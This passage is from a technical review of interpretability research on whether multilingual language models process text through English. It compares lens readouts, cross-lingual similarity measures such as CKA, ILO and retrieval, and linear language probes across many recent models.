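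The researchers had expected instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot, to push models towards English, because instruction data is often less multilingual than the original training text. But the base and tuned versions gave broadly similar results, differing much less than stages of pretraining did. Findings about latent language in base models may therefore carry over to their chat versions, at least at the size of most models in the study, 7 to 9 billion parameters.

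### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose another way to correct for drift. Instead of training a lens to predict the output, they measure how a small change to a hidden state affects the model's later states. If raising one entry of the state at layer 20 by 0.01 raises some entry of the final state by 0.02, the effect is 2. A Jacobian is a table of all such effects, and the Jacobian lens uses its average:

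$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t',L}}{\partial x_{t,\ell}}\right], \qquad p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, x_{t,\ell})\big)$$

Here $L$ is the last layer, and the average covers a thousand short texts and all pairs of positions with $t' \ge t$. The result shows which words a state generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later in the text. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the ordinary logit lens.

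To compare the lenses, the researchers wrote prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the question nor the answer, and checked how highly each lens ranked that concept. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets of prompts, and clearly beat the logit lens on the multilingual set and on one involving typos. But the logit lens recovered much of the same content in later layers.

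The Jacobian lens corrects for drift, but it still showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers on the Chinese question about the opposite of 小 ("small").

The researchers then tested whether these English words affected the model's answer. Each token has its own direction under the Jacobian lens. They swapped the state's components along the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", leaving the rest of the state unchanged. The model's answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). The word "Chinese" also appeared in the readouts, which the researchers take as a sign that the model in some sense thinks in English and separately tracks which language to answer in.

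This is better evidence than a readout, because it shows that the model was using whatever lay along those directions. But it comes from only one prompt, and it doesn't show that the model was using an English word. The direction for "big" is the one that, on average, makes the model more likely to say "big". If the thousand texts were mostly English, a language-neutral concept of large size would also make "big" more likely, so the direction could well represent that concept rather than the English word. Repeating the exchange with the French words for "big" and "long" would help distinguish these possibilities.

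A second experiment shows that an English word can appear in a readout without affecting the model's answer. The researchers used eight passages, including one in Spanish, and swapped the direction for the name of each passage's language with the direction for another language's name, such as "Spanish" with "French". When asked which language the Spanish passage was in, the model said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. The language's name appeared about equally often in the readouts for all four tasks, but the model depended on it only for the first two.

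So the model doesn't seem to need an English label for Spanish in order to write Spanish. But the experiment changed only the name of the language, so it doesn't show whether the ideas in the passage went through anything English.

Other results weaken an argument against the pivot. Wendler and colleagues took the small share of Llama-2's states that lines up with token vectors as a sign that English words aren't the main content. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests of two-step reasoning, the part of a concept that a few token directions could reproduce was also small, typically 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Yet swapping only that part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, while swapping only the rest did so in 28 per cent. A small readable part can therefore have a large effect on the answer. It is less clear whether this holds for multilingual text, because these tests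 weren't about language.

The Jacobian lens has some of the same biases as the logit lens. It has one direction per token, so it still underrepresents words that the tokenizer splits. Its readouts were also mostly noise in the first third of the network, where a model would first turn a foreign word into shared meaning. It is unclear whether those layers contain no readable concepts or the lens fails to detect them.

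### Chinese readouts from English speech

*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that English input did not give readouts almost entirely in English in Qwen3-Omni, a model that accepts sound as well as text. It should have done so if English readouts meant that models generally work in English. In Qwen3-Omni, an encoder turns the sound into vectors, which then pass through 48 layers like those of an ordinary language model. The researchers applied the logit lens at the audio positions in layers 17 to 38, about 35 to 80 per cent of the way through.

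Collecting the top word at each layer and position for 948 clips gave 863,770 readouts. Of those that were real words, 52.6 per cent were English and 38.5 per cent Chinese, although the clips and written questions were all in English. No other language exceeded 4.3 per cent. For one music clip, the word for "music" appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian.

Some Chinese tokens might be common in any readout, so the researchers checked whether the words matched the sounds. The Chinese word for "music" was the top token at least once in 30 per cent of the music clips but only 6 per cent of the others. Chinese words for "bird" were 9 to 20 times as common on birdsong as elsewhere. At least some of the Chinese readouts therefore reflect the sounds in the clips.

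The 38.5 per cent figure is less reliable. The check covers only a few words, and counting only real words may favour Chinese over English, because a single Chinese character is often a word while many English tokens are fragments. Fan and colleagues also used the logit lens, not the Jacobian lens, and studied only one model family. We can't tell how much of the Chinese is specific to audio input, since an audio clip doesn't give the model English tokens to copy.

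Even so, the result fits poorly with the idea that all models pivot through English. Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba and were presumably trained on a lot of Chinese text. The researchers' explanation is that the model holds a language-neutral concept and the lens labels it with the nearest token. If so, a bilingual vocabulary would produce bilingual readouts even when the input is in one language.

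### What survives of the pivot claim

Llama-2's lean towards English is probably real. The logit lens shows it even in translations between two non-English languages, and the mixture, which doesn't use the output matrix, also assigns some non-English text to English. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their partial agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. In Aya-23, the mixture finds a similar lean over fewer layers, and in Apertus, neither method finds much English.

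These readouts are much harder to defend as a measure of how much of a model's processing happens in English. The same states in Llama-3.1 look English under one method and Turkish or Hindi under another, so any percentage depends on the method as much as on the model. Comparisons between models are safer if researchers use the same method throughout, though differences in vocabulary can still distort them.

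There is still no direct evidence for the stronger claim that a model turns foreign words into English ones. Testing it would require an effect that comes from the English word rather than the concept. For example, "light" can mean "not heavy" or "not dark", while Chinese has separate words for these. If a Chinese question about weight made a model more likely to mention brightness, and changing the direction for "light" removed the effect, that would be good evidence that the model had used the English word internally.

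## Evidence from comparing translated sentences layer by layer

Researchers can also compare hidden states directly, without turning them into words. If a model represents a Turkish sentence and its English translation similarly, their hidden states should be closer to each other than to those of unrelated sentences. This is true in most multilingual models, usually most clearly in the middle layers. How much the languages share is harder to determine, because common similarity measures give conflicting results for the same models.

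### Turning a sentence into one vector

A sentence of twelve tokens has twelve hidden states at each layer, and its translation may have twenty. Most measures need one vector per sentence. One option is the state at the last token, which Wu and colleagues used. But it partly reflects what the model is about to write, and the last token is often just a full stop. Averaging all the states avoids relying on one position, but it gives full weight to the early tokens, where the model has little context. A compromise is to weight each state by its position:

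$$v_\ell = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,x_{t,\ell}}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} t}$$

In a three-token sentence, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

*Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026) compares these three methods with two that use prompts. One prompt is an English request to give the sentence's meaning in one word, so the resulting vectors also reflect how well the model combines English with the other language. No method was best for every model and task, but the position-weighted average was best most often.

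### Cosine similarity and anisotropy

The usual way to compare two vectors $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose hidden states had only two entries, the first nearly the same for all text and the second indicating whether a review is good or bad. A good review might have the state (10, 1) and a bad one (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98, even though their second entries, which carry the meaning, are opposite. Subtracting the shared part, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine similarity is −1.

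This is the effect of anisotropy, and real models show it to a similar degree. For *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured the cosine between random pairs of hidden states in 21 models. At the layers where languages appeared to share most, the average ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. A cosine of 0.95 between a Turkish sentence and its English translation is therefore evidence of shared meaning only if unrelated sentences score lower.

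The cosine gap makes that comparison. For $N$ sentences $s_i$ with translations $t_i$, it subtracts the average over all possible pairs from the average over true translations:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \cos(s_i,t_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(s_i,t_j)$$

Subtracting an average state, as in the example, also helps. A single average for all languages removes what every state has in common but keeps the distance between Turkish and English, while a separate average for each language removes that distance too. A researcher who subtracts separate averages could therefore find that two languages overlap almost perfectly even though their states are far apart in the model.

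### Translation retrieval and alignment with English

Retrieval asks whether a sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language is its own translation. The score at a given layer is the share of sentences for which it is:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_j \cos(s_i,t_j) = i\big]$$

With 1,000 candidates, guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. Anisotropy affects retrieval less because only the ranking matters. If the English good review has the state (10, 1), its French translation (10, 0.8) and the French bad review (10, −1), then the English review's cosine is 0.9998 with the translation and 0.98 with the bad review. Both are high, but the correct translation still ranks first.

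A difference between the languages can still cause wrong matches. If the French good and bad reviews were at (10, 5) and (10, 3) instead, they would differ from each other exactly as the English ones do, but both English reviews would have the French bad review as their nearest neighbour. A state that is the nearest neighbour of many others is called a hub. Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) reduces this effect. It doubles the cosine between two sentences and subtracts each sentence's average cosine with its nearest neighbours in the other language, often the nearest ten, so that a sentence close to everything loses its advantage.

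Retrieval scores also depend on the other candidate sentences. If each candidate is about a different subject, a shared name or topic may be enough to find the correct translation.

Some researchers measure every language against English. The best-known score of this kind is MEXA, by Kargaran and others (2025), which is based on retrieval between English and the other language. Al Ali and colleagues follow MEXA in computing alignment at every layer and keeping the highest value. With plain retrieval, the score for language $a$ would be

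$$E_a = \max_\ell R_\ell(a,\text{English})$$

Such a score can rank languages by how well they line up with English, but it doesn't show whether, say, Hindi and Turkish line up with each other.

### Comparing whole sets of states

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the arrangement of many sentences at once. If two sentences are close together in English, are their translations also close together in Turkish? Let $X$ and $Y$ be matrices with one row per sentence and one column per entry of the vector, after subtracting each column's average. The dot product of rows $i$ and $j$ of $X$, written $K_{ij}$, measures how similar two sentences are in one language, and $M_{ij}$ does the same for their translations in $Y$. Linear CKA compares the two sets of similarities:

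$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} M_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2 \,\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^2}}$$

CKA lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't change if one set of states is rotated. The states for two languages could therefore lie in completely different directions and still have a CKA of 1, so a high CKA doesn't establish that the languages share a concept space.

CKA can also depend almost entirely on a few entries with high variance. For example, one entry might record sentence length, have a variance of 100 and match perfectly across translations, while another might record meaning, have a variance of 1 and not match at all. If the two entries are unrelated, CKA is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999.

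Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) gives every entry equal weight. For each of the $d$ entries, it takes the correlation $\rho$ between the values for the sentences and the values for their translations, ignores the sign, and averages:

$$\mathrm{ANC}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big|\rho(X_{:,j},Y_{:,j})\big|$$

In the same example, ANC would be 0.5, because only one of the two entries matches. Unlike CKA, ANC is high only when both languages use the same entries for the same information.

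Interlingual local overlap (ILO) asks how thoroughly languages mix. It pools the hidden states of tokens from all $L$ languages and finds each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine. For language $a$, the bridge score $B_a$ is the share of tokens whose neighbours include at least three other languages. The reach score $C_a$ is the share of the other $L-1$ languages that appear among the neighbours of any of its tokens. ILO is their harmonic mean, averaged over languages:

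$$\mathrm{ILO} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_a \frac{2B_aC_a}{B_a+C_a}$$

If 40 per cent of Turkish tokens have such mixed neighbours, and every other language appears at least once, Turkish scores 2 × 0.4 × 1 / 1.4, or 0.57.

ILO doesn't take into account that the sentences are translations. A French comma surrounded by commas from four other languages raises the score as much as a French word surrounded by its translations. A high score therefore shows that the languages occupy the same regions, which a shared concept space requires, but not that words with the same meaning are close together.

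### A comparison of 21 models

Holmström and colleagues computed CKA, ANC and ILO for 21 base models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They also computed mixture dominance, the share of tokens whose states fit another language's statistical distribution better than their own language's. The models came from five families. BLOOM and XGLM are older and multilingual, OPT is older and trained mainly on English, and Qwen3 and SmolLM3 are more recent. The text was 1,012 sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of professional translations, in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish.

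In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM, sharing rose through the middle layers and fell towards the output. Mixture dominance peaked at layer 14 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, and ILO peaked at layer 19 of 48 in XGLM-4.5B, both at a relative depth of about 0.4. This pattern agrees with the three phases in the vocabulary readouts, even though the method uses no output matrix and the model isn't answering a question.

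To find out which measure is most useful, the researchers trained each model further on English examples of five tasks, including reading comprehension and topic classification, then tested it in up to nine other languages. The transfer score in the table is the average result. The table shows ILO and mixture dominance for each model's best layer, and ANC and CKA as averages over layers.

| Model | ILO | ANC | CKA | Mixture dominance | Transfer score | Cosine of random states | Directions holding 98% of variance |
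|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 2 |

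Mixture dominance ranks XGLM level with OPT, with almost no sharing. Yet XGLM transfers far better than OPT, and ILO ranks it slightly above BLOOM-7.1B. Both measures used the same tokens, so differences in the text don't explain the disagreement.

It comes from a step before the mixture is fitted, when the method keeps only the directions that together hold 98 per cent of the variance in the states. In Qwen3-8B this leaves two directions out of 4,096, and those two contain almost no information about language, although a simple classifier can recover the language from the discarded ones. The mixture then can't separate the languages, and the method counts this as sharing. In XGLM-4.5B, the method keeps about 1,700 directions, enough to tell the languages apart, and reports almost no sharing. So the score depends more on how the variance is distributed than on whether languages share a space.

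Holmström and colleagues then ranked the models by each measure and compared each ranking with the ranking by transfer score. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

| Measure | Correlation with transfer | Controlling for model size | Without OPT | Tasks with a significant correlation | p-value within families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 5 of 5 | 0.014 |
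| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 5 of 5 | 0.40 |
| Mixture dominance | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 2 of 5 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0 of 5 | 0.93 |

The last column comes from shuffling the transfer scores among models of the same family. This tests whether a measure can rank models within a family, such as the five Qwen3 models, rather than just tell Qwen3 from OPT. Only ILO passed this test. ANC's high correlation seems to come mostly from differences between families, which also differ in training data and architecture.

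The researchers attribute CKA's poor result to the direction that all hidden states share. That can't be the full explanation, because their formula subtracts each column's average before the comparison. It seems more likely that a few high-variance directions dominate the score, as sentence length did in the example above.

Anisotropy barely affected the token-level ILO results. Subtracting the overall average state to correct for it changed a model's best score by 0.003 on average and by 0.010 at most. When the researchers computed ILO on averaged sentence vectors instead, the same correction changed the best score by up to 0.127, but the sentence-level scores still had a correlation of 0.93 with transfer.

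Holmström and colleagues stress that ILO is not a validated measure of sharing. The correlations don't show that sharing causes transfer, since varied training data could produce both. The 21 models come from only five families, so they amount to far fewer than 21 independent cases. ILO may also correlate well with transfer partly because transfer itself depends on languages mixing locally. The ten languages all have plenty of training text, and the researchers didn't vary the number of neighbours or the threshold of three languages. Every measure was also somewhat higher for models whose tokenizers share more vocabulary between languages.

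Their detailed results also show that XGLM-7.5B has the lowest ILO of the five XGLM models (0.24) but the best average transfer, about 0.60. Fine-tuning it on the English tasks raised its ILO by 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the task. This training changed the measures very little in most models, but for XGLM-7.5B the base model's states were a poor guide to those of the fine-tuned model that was tested.

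Instruction tuning changed ILO by at most 0.03 in Qwen3 and SmolLM3, but raised it by 0.09 to 0.15 in BLOOM, where the smallest model went from 0.25 to 0.37. The similarity that Bayazit and colleagues found between base and chat models may therefore not hold for models that share less across languages before instruction tuning.

### Models with two kinds of attention

The smooth rise and fall may be specific to full-attention layers. Many recent open-weight models are hybrids that replace most of these layers with recurrent ones. A full-attention layer lets each position draw directly on every earlier position, while a recurrent layer compresses the earlier text into a running state of fixed size.

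Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*, compared four hybrids with similar models that aren't hybrids. They measured alignment between English and 13 languages, from French to Bambara, with SoftCKA, a version of CKA that doesn't reduce a sentence to one vector. For a sentence and its translation, it fills a table with the similarity between every token in one and every token in the other. It then subtracts the row and column averages and adds up the squares of what remains, giving $h_{12}$. Comparing each sentence with itself gives $h_{11}$ and $h_{22}$. Over all sentence pairs,

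$$\mathrm{SoftCKA} = \frac{\sum h_{12}}{\sqrt{\sum h_{11}\,\sum h_{22}}}$$

In the models without recurrent layers, alignment rose smoothly towards the middle and declined in the final layers. In the hybrid models, it moved in jumps, rising before each full-attention layer and changing most sharply at the first one. Models that limit some attention layers to a window of nearby text didn't show these jumps, so the recurrent layers probably cause them.

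Three of the four hybrids also aligned other languages with English less closely than their counterparts did, for all 13 languages in Granite, 11 in Ring and 10 in Qwen3.5. Results were mixed for the fourth pair, from the OLMo family. That pair is the best controlled, since the models in the other pairs differ in more than their attention layers, but it is also the least informative because its developers deliberately left out multilingual training data. Lower alignment didn't clearly make the hybrids worse. They generally scored higher on multilingual benchmarks, though most of them are also newer, and neither design consistently had the smaller gap between English and other languages.

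SoftCKA is a new measure, and the researchers note that smooth curves don't prove that it measures what they intend. The position of the jumps is stronger evidence, because it follows the layout of the layers in every hybrid they examined. A relative depth of 0.4 may therefore mean something quite different in a recent hybrid than in Qwen3-8B.

### Models trained on one language each

If similar states require an English pivot, or even shared parameters, two models each trained on only one language shouldn't have them. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* using the Goldfish models, which share an architecture but have separate vocabularies, parameters and training text. They used models for nine languages, each with 125 million parameters and about a gigabyte of training text. An audit found at most 0.1 per cent English in the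 non-English training text.

The researchers ran parallel sentences through each pair of models and computed CKA. As a control, they shuffled the sentences on one side, so that each English sentence was compared with a French one that wasn't its translation. On FLORES-200, the last-layer results averaged over all 36 language pairs were:

| How states were combined | True translations | Shuffled |
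|---|---|---|
| Position-weighted average | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Plain average | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Word by word | 0.38 | 0.03 |

The shuffled control is necessary because even unrelated sentences reach 0.17. But the gap between true and shuffled translations is large for every language pair and doesn't depend on the models sharing a design. Five models of about a billion parameters, from different research groups, averaged 0.71 for true translations and 0.18 for shuffled ones.

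Similarity increased with the amount of training text and was higher for English and German (0.82) than for Chinese and Arabic (0.64). Differences in grammar predicted similarity better than any other measure of language distance the researchers tried. Pairing English with Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek or Amharic also produced clear gaps.

The gap shows that translations resemble each other, but shared meaning may not be the only reason. A sentence and its translation also tend to match in length, numbers and proper names, and shuffling breaks those matches too. The much lower word-by-word scores suggest that whole sentences have more in common than their individual words do. A stricter control would swap in sentences that have the same length and mention the same names but have a different meaning.

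In the models' raw coordinates, a sentence's nearest neighbour in the other model was its translation only 0.2 per cent of the time, averaged over all language pairs. Zhou and colleagues then used about 4,000 parallel sentences to fit one rotation for each pair of models, to bring their coordinates into line. After rotation, the nearest neighbour was the translation for 89 per cent of new sentences, or 78 per cent when the 4,000 sentences were added to the candidates. More flexible mappings brought the states closer together on average but retrieved fewer translations (81 per cent), probably because they distorted the angles that retrieval depends on.

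The rotation also worked on a different task. The researchers took the English model's state for one country, rotated it, and put it into the German model in place of the state for another country. The capital of the first country became more probable in 85 per cent of cases, compared with about half for random states. In the other four languages tested, the rate was between 66 and 85 per cent.

So translations can have similar patterns of states without passing through English or being processed by the same model. Much of the structure apparently comes from the languages and the world they describe. This weakens CKA as evidence for a shared space, because two separate models reach high values without sharing a space. A multilingual model may also put the languages in the same place, so that no rotation is needed to line them up. This would also explain why CKA was almost flat across layers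 in the Goldfish models, while ILO rises and falls in multilingual ones.

### Whether alignment with English is enough

Alignment with English predicts how well a model handles a language, at least when comparing languages within one model. Al Ali and colleagues tested 27 combinations of sentence vector and alignment score on Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-12B and Ministral-3-14B, in base and instruction-tuned versions, across 44 languages. The best combination for each model had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.97 with accuracy on the Belebele reading test. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of many combinations tried on the same data.

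Translation is a better test of the pivot claim because it involves two languages. If a model translates from Turkish to Hindi through English, its quality should depend on how well each language aligns with English, and not on how well they align with each other. The researchers looked for the weighted mix of these three alignments that best predicted quality over all pairs. To compare different target languages, they measured quality by how much more probable the source sentence $x$ made the translation $y$:

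$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

The direct alignment between source and target got a weight of at most 12 per cent, and often zero. The researchers take this as evidence that the models use English as a pivot.

A simpler explanation is that the two English scores may just measure how well the model handles the source and target languages, which would be expected to determine translation quality. A language with a lot of good training text tends to be well aligned with every other language, not just English. In Qwen3-14B, most of the scores for alignment with English had a correlation above 0.8 with the average alignment to the other languages. Running the same analysis with Spanish in place of English would help, because if Spanish predicted quality equally well, English would have no special role.

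The result also depends on the measure of quality. The formula uses the model's own probabilities, so it partly reflects the model's confidence. With a standard score that compares translations with human ones, direct alignment got most of the weight in both versions of Gemma, though adding it raised the correlation by only about 0.05. In a separate test of seven pairs of closely related languages, direct alignment got 84 to 88 per cent of the weight in the base models. That test had only 14 data points, and related languages share many tokens, but it suggests that English alignment is a poor predictor of how a model handles closely related languages.

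### African languages

Holmström and colleagues compared only languages with plenty of training text, so it is unclear whether their ranking of measures holds for languages with less. Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, tested five measures on 12 African languages. They used three encoders built for African languages. Encoders read text in both directions and don't generate it. For 272 combinations of task, source language and target language, they trained each model on the source and tested it on the target, for a total of 816 runs. The tasks were finding names, labelling parts of speech and judging the sentiment of tweets.

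The cosine gap, retrieval and CSLS had average correlations of about 0.4 with performance. CKA again had the lowest, at 0.10. The other measures were about as useful as a database of language family trees, which requires no model. Their correlations were also far below the 0.90 that Idris and colleagues cite for MEXA, although that figure comes from other models and tasks.

For name-finding, a larger cosine gap was associated with better transfer within each model, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.60, but the correlation was −0.18 when the researchers pooled all 396 results across models. One model, AfriBERTa, had the largest average gap but the worst performance, and this difference between models outweighed the pattern within each one. Cosine gaps of the same size, such as 0.03, therefore don't mean the same thing in different models.

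None of the measures worked well for sentiment. The researchers blame the difference between the formal sentences used to measure similarity and the tweets, which have informal spelling and mix languages. If they are right, similarity on clean translations may be weak evidence about misspelled text. However, this task covered only 30 language pairs.

An overall score can also hide similarities in one kind of content. Said and Shock (2026), in *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, looked for such a similarity in Gemma 4 31B, a 60-layer model. They used another model to translate sentences about African and Western cities, languages, foods and landmarks into nine African languages and three controls (Danish, Finnish and Quechua). For each language, they subtracted the average state for sentences about the West from the average state for sentences about Africa. The resulting vector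 represents how the model distinguishes the two regions in that language.

These vectors were more similar among African languages than between African languages and the controls. A third of the way through the network, the average cosine was 0.75 among African languages and 0.35 between them and the controls. By the last layer the averages were 0.82 and 0.74, so the difference had mostly disappeared. The similarity extended across language families at five of the twelve sampled layers, which suggests that ancestry isn't the only cause. Family still seemed to matter within Nigeria. Yoruba and Igbo, which are related, were closer to each other than to Hausa at eleven of the twelve layers.

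Said and Shock call this a regional semantic hub, by which they mean only greater similarity on this one contrast. It isn't evidence that the model has a general space for African languages. Their significance tests treat pairs such as Yoruba–Igbo and Yoruba–Hausa as independent, although both contain Yoruba, so they present the tests as descriptive. They report no independent human check of the translations, and translation quality or tokenization could produce part of the pattern. In a smaller test on Aya Expanse 32B, the pattern appeared at only two of eleven layers.

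In the same study, the results again depended heavily on the measure. At the same layer of Gemma, one measure of similarity to English ranged from 0.62 to 0.69 across all twelve languages, while another ranged from 0.50 to 0.79. Aya scored higher than Gemma on the first measure and lower on the second at every depth compared.

### What a sound measurement must report

A similarity score needs a baseline from the same model and layer, including at least the score for shuffled sentences and the average cosine between random states. Holmström and colleagues also recommend reporting how many directions hold most of the variance. The average cosine alone isn't enough, since it is 0.99 for both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, but holding most of the variance takes 3,477 directions in OPT-6.7B and only two in Qwen3-8B.

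Researchers should state how they formed the vectors and whether they subtracted one average for all languages or a separate one for each. They should show the whole curve across layers, not just the peak, and say whether they chose the layer and the measure before or after seeing which gave the best result. They should report results separately for each model and language, because averaging can reverse a trend or hide a language that the model handles badly.

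The measure also has to fit the claim. CKA can support the claim that two languages have a similar internal structure, but the claim that they occupy the same part of the space needs a measure that is sensitive to position, such as ILO or retrieval without a fitted rotation. A test of whether a particular meaning has converged should include wrong answers that are hard to reject, such as a sentence with the same names and nearly the same words but the opposite meaning.

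## Evidence from probes: what remains of language and spelling

A Turkish sentence and its English translation can have similar hidden states in the middle layers and still differ in ways that reveal the language of each. Similarity scores don't measure what remains of that difference, so researchers train linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property such as language from the hidden state. In most of the models tested so far, a probe can identify the language at every depth, while the exact word becomes harder to recover towards the middle.

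### How a linear probe works

To test whether layer 18 of a model records the language of a text, a researcher might run 1,000 sentences in each of ten languages through the model and save the hidden states from that layer. The probe has a vector of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each language $k$. It gives a state $x$ the score

$$s_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k$$

and predicts the language with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights until the probe gets as many as possible of, say, 800 sentences per language right. The researcher then tests it on the other 200. The language model itself doesn't change. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, and training a separate probe for each layer gives a curve across the network.

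A probe can score low even when the state contains the information. Suppose a state has two entries, and the text is French when they have the same sign, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but English when the signs differ. The state determines the language, but no straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe fails where a non-linear one could succeed. Researchers still mostly prefer linear probes, because a more powerful classifier may compute the answer itself rather than read it from the state.

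Even a linear probe can memorize its training examples. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, checked for this with a control task, a method they take from Hewitt and Liang (2019). They gave every distinct word form a random label, so that "cats" might always count as past tense and "walked" as plural, and trained an identical probe to predict these labels. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

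$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

If a probe identifies plurals with 95 per cent accuracy and its control reaches 45 per cent, the selectivity is 0.5. If the control reached 93 per cent instead, the probe could have got most of its answers by memorizing a label for each word. Language probes have a similar weakness, since they may recognize French from words like "de" and "la", which recur in the test sentences.

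A probe can also decode information that the model doesn't use. When Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a Spanish passage, the name of the language appeared in the readouts whatever the task, but changing that name didn't stop the model from writing Spanish. Li and Subramani caution that their classifiers, too, detect only correlations. High accuracy therefore shows that information is available to later layers, but testing whether those layers depend on it requires an intervention.

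### Language identity across the layers

Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained linear probes on all 268 layers of six models to distinguish English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese from the hidden state at the last token of each sentence. They used 5,000 training sentences per language. Averaged over layers, accuracy was between 92.9 and 96.2 per cent in five models and 85.5 per cent in the sixth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. For Chinese in that model, accuracy averaged only 71.6 per cent and was 59.2 per cent at the last layer. These results don't support the paper's claim that accuracy was above 90 per cent in every layer after the embeddings. A non-linear probe raised GPT-OSS-20B's average for Chinese to 80.1 per cent, so some of the missing information was present in a form that the linear probe couldn't use.

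Before the first layer, accuracy was near the 20 per cent expected from guessing, then rose by an average of 76 points in a single layer. Kim and Lee see this as a sharp reorganization that separates the languages. However, the state at the last position initially contains only the last token, which may be the same full stop or end marker in every language. The first attention step brings in information from the rest of the sentence, so accuracy would jump even if the model did nothing special to separate languages. In OpenMath2-8B, the starting accuracies were 0, 0, 20, 40 and 40 per cent, as we would see if each of five training runs had assigned every sentence to a single language.

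Holmström and colleagues got more consistent results with their ten languages. A probe on the full hidden state identified the language with at least 96 per cent accuracy at every layer of all 21 models, including Qwen3-8B, where the languages overlap a lot, and OPT-6.7B, where they overlap little. A probe can therefore tell languages apart even when they overlap a lot, because it needs only a small difference if that difference is consistent. But because its accuracy is always so close to 100 per cent, the probe can't show whether the difference between languages shrinks in the middle layers.

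A harder test leaves more room to see a change. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) trained a probe to distinguish about 200 languages in Llama 3.2 1B, using 5,000 sentences per language. They report F1, which combines the share of a language's sentences that the probe identifies with how often the probe is right when it guesses that language. The average F1 fell from 0.91 in the first layer to 0.88 by the sixth and stayed at 0.88 or 0.89 afterwards, but the F1 for Spanish rose from 0.93 to 0.97.

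The exception is Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers contain 128 small networks ("experts") and send each token through only 6 of them. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026), which is mainly about how the model refuses harmful requests, reports that a language probe's accuracy fell from 99.6 per cent at layer 1 to 40 per cent at layer 11, then recovered to 96 per cent by layer 18, the last.

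| Study | Models | Languages | Guessing | State used by the probe | Result across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Lee | 6, up to 20B | 5 | 20% | last token | 85.5–96.2% on average, depending on the model |
| Holmström and colleagues | 21, up to 14B | 10 | 10% | full state | at least 96% |
| Martins and Dunn | Llama 3.2 1B | about 200 | about 0.5% | sentence average | F1 of 0.88–0.91 |
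| Kompella and Mahajan | Sarvam-30B | 6 | 17% | not stated | 99.6%, then 40%, then 96% |

### Why Sarvam's result differs

The choice of languages probably does not explain the fall in Sarvam. Its six languages (English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam) are normally written in six different scripts, which should make them easy to distinguish. In Martins and Dunn's results, Thai, the only language in its script, had an F1 of about 1.0 at every layer, while Hindi stayed between 0.74 and 0.77 because the probe confused it with other languages written in Devanagari.

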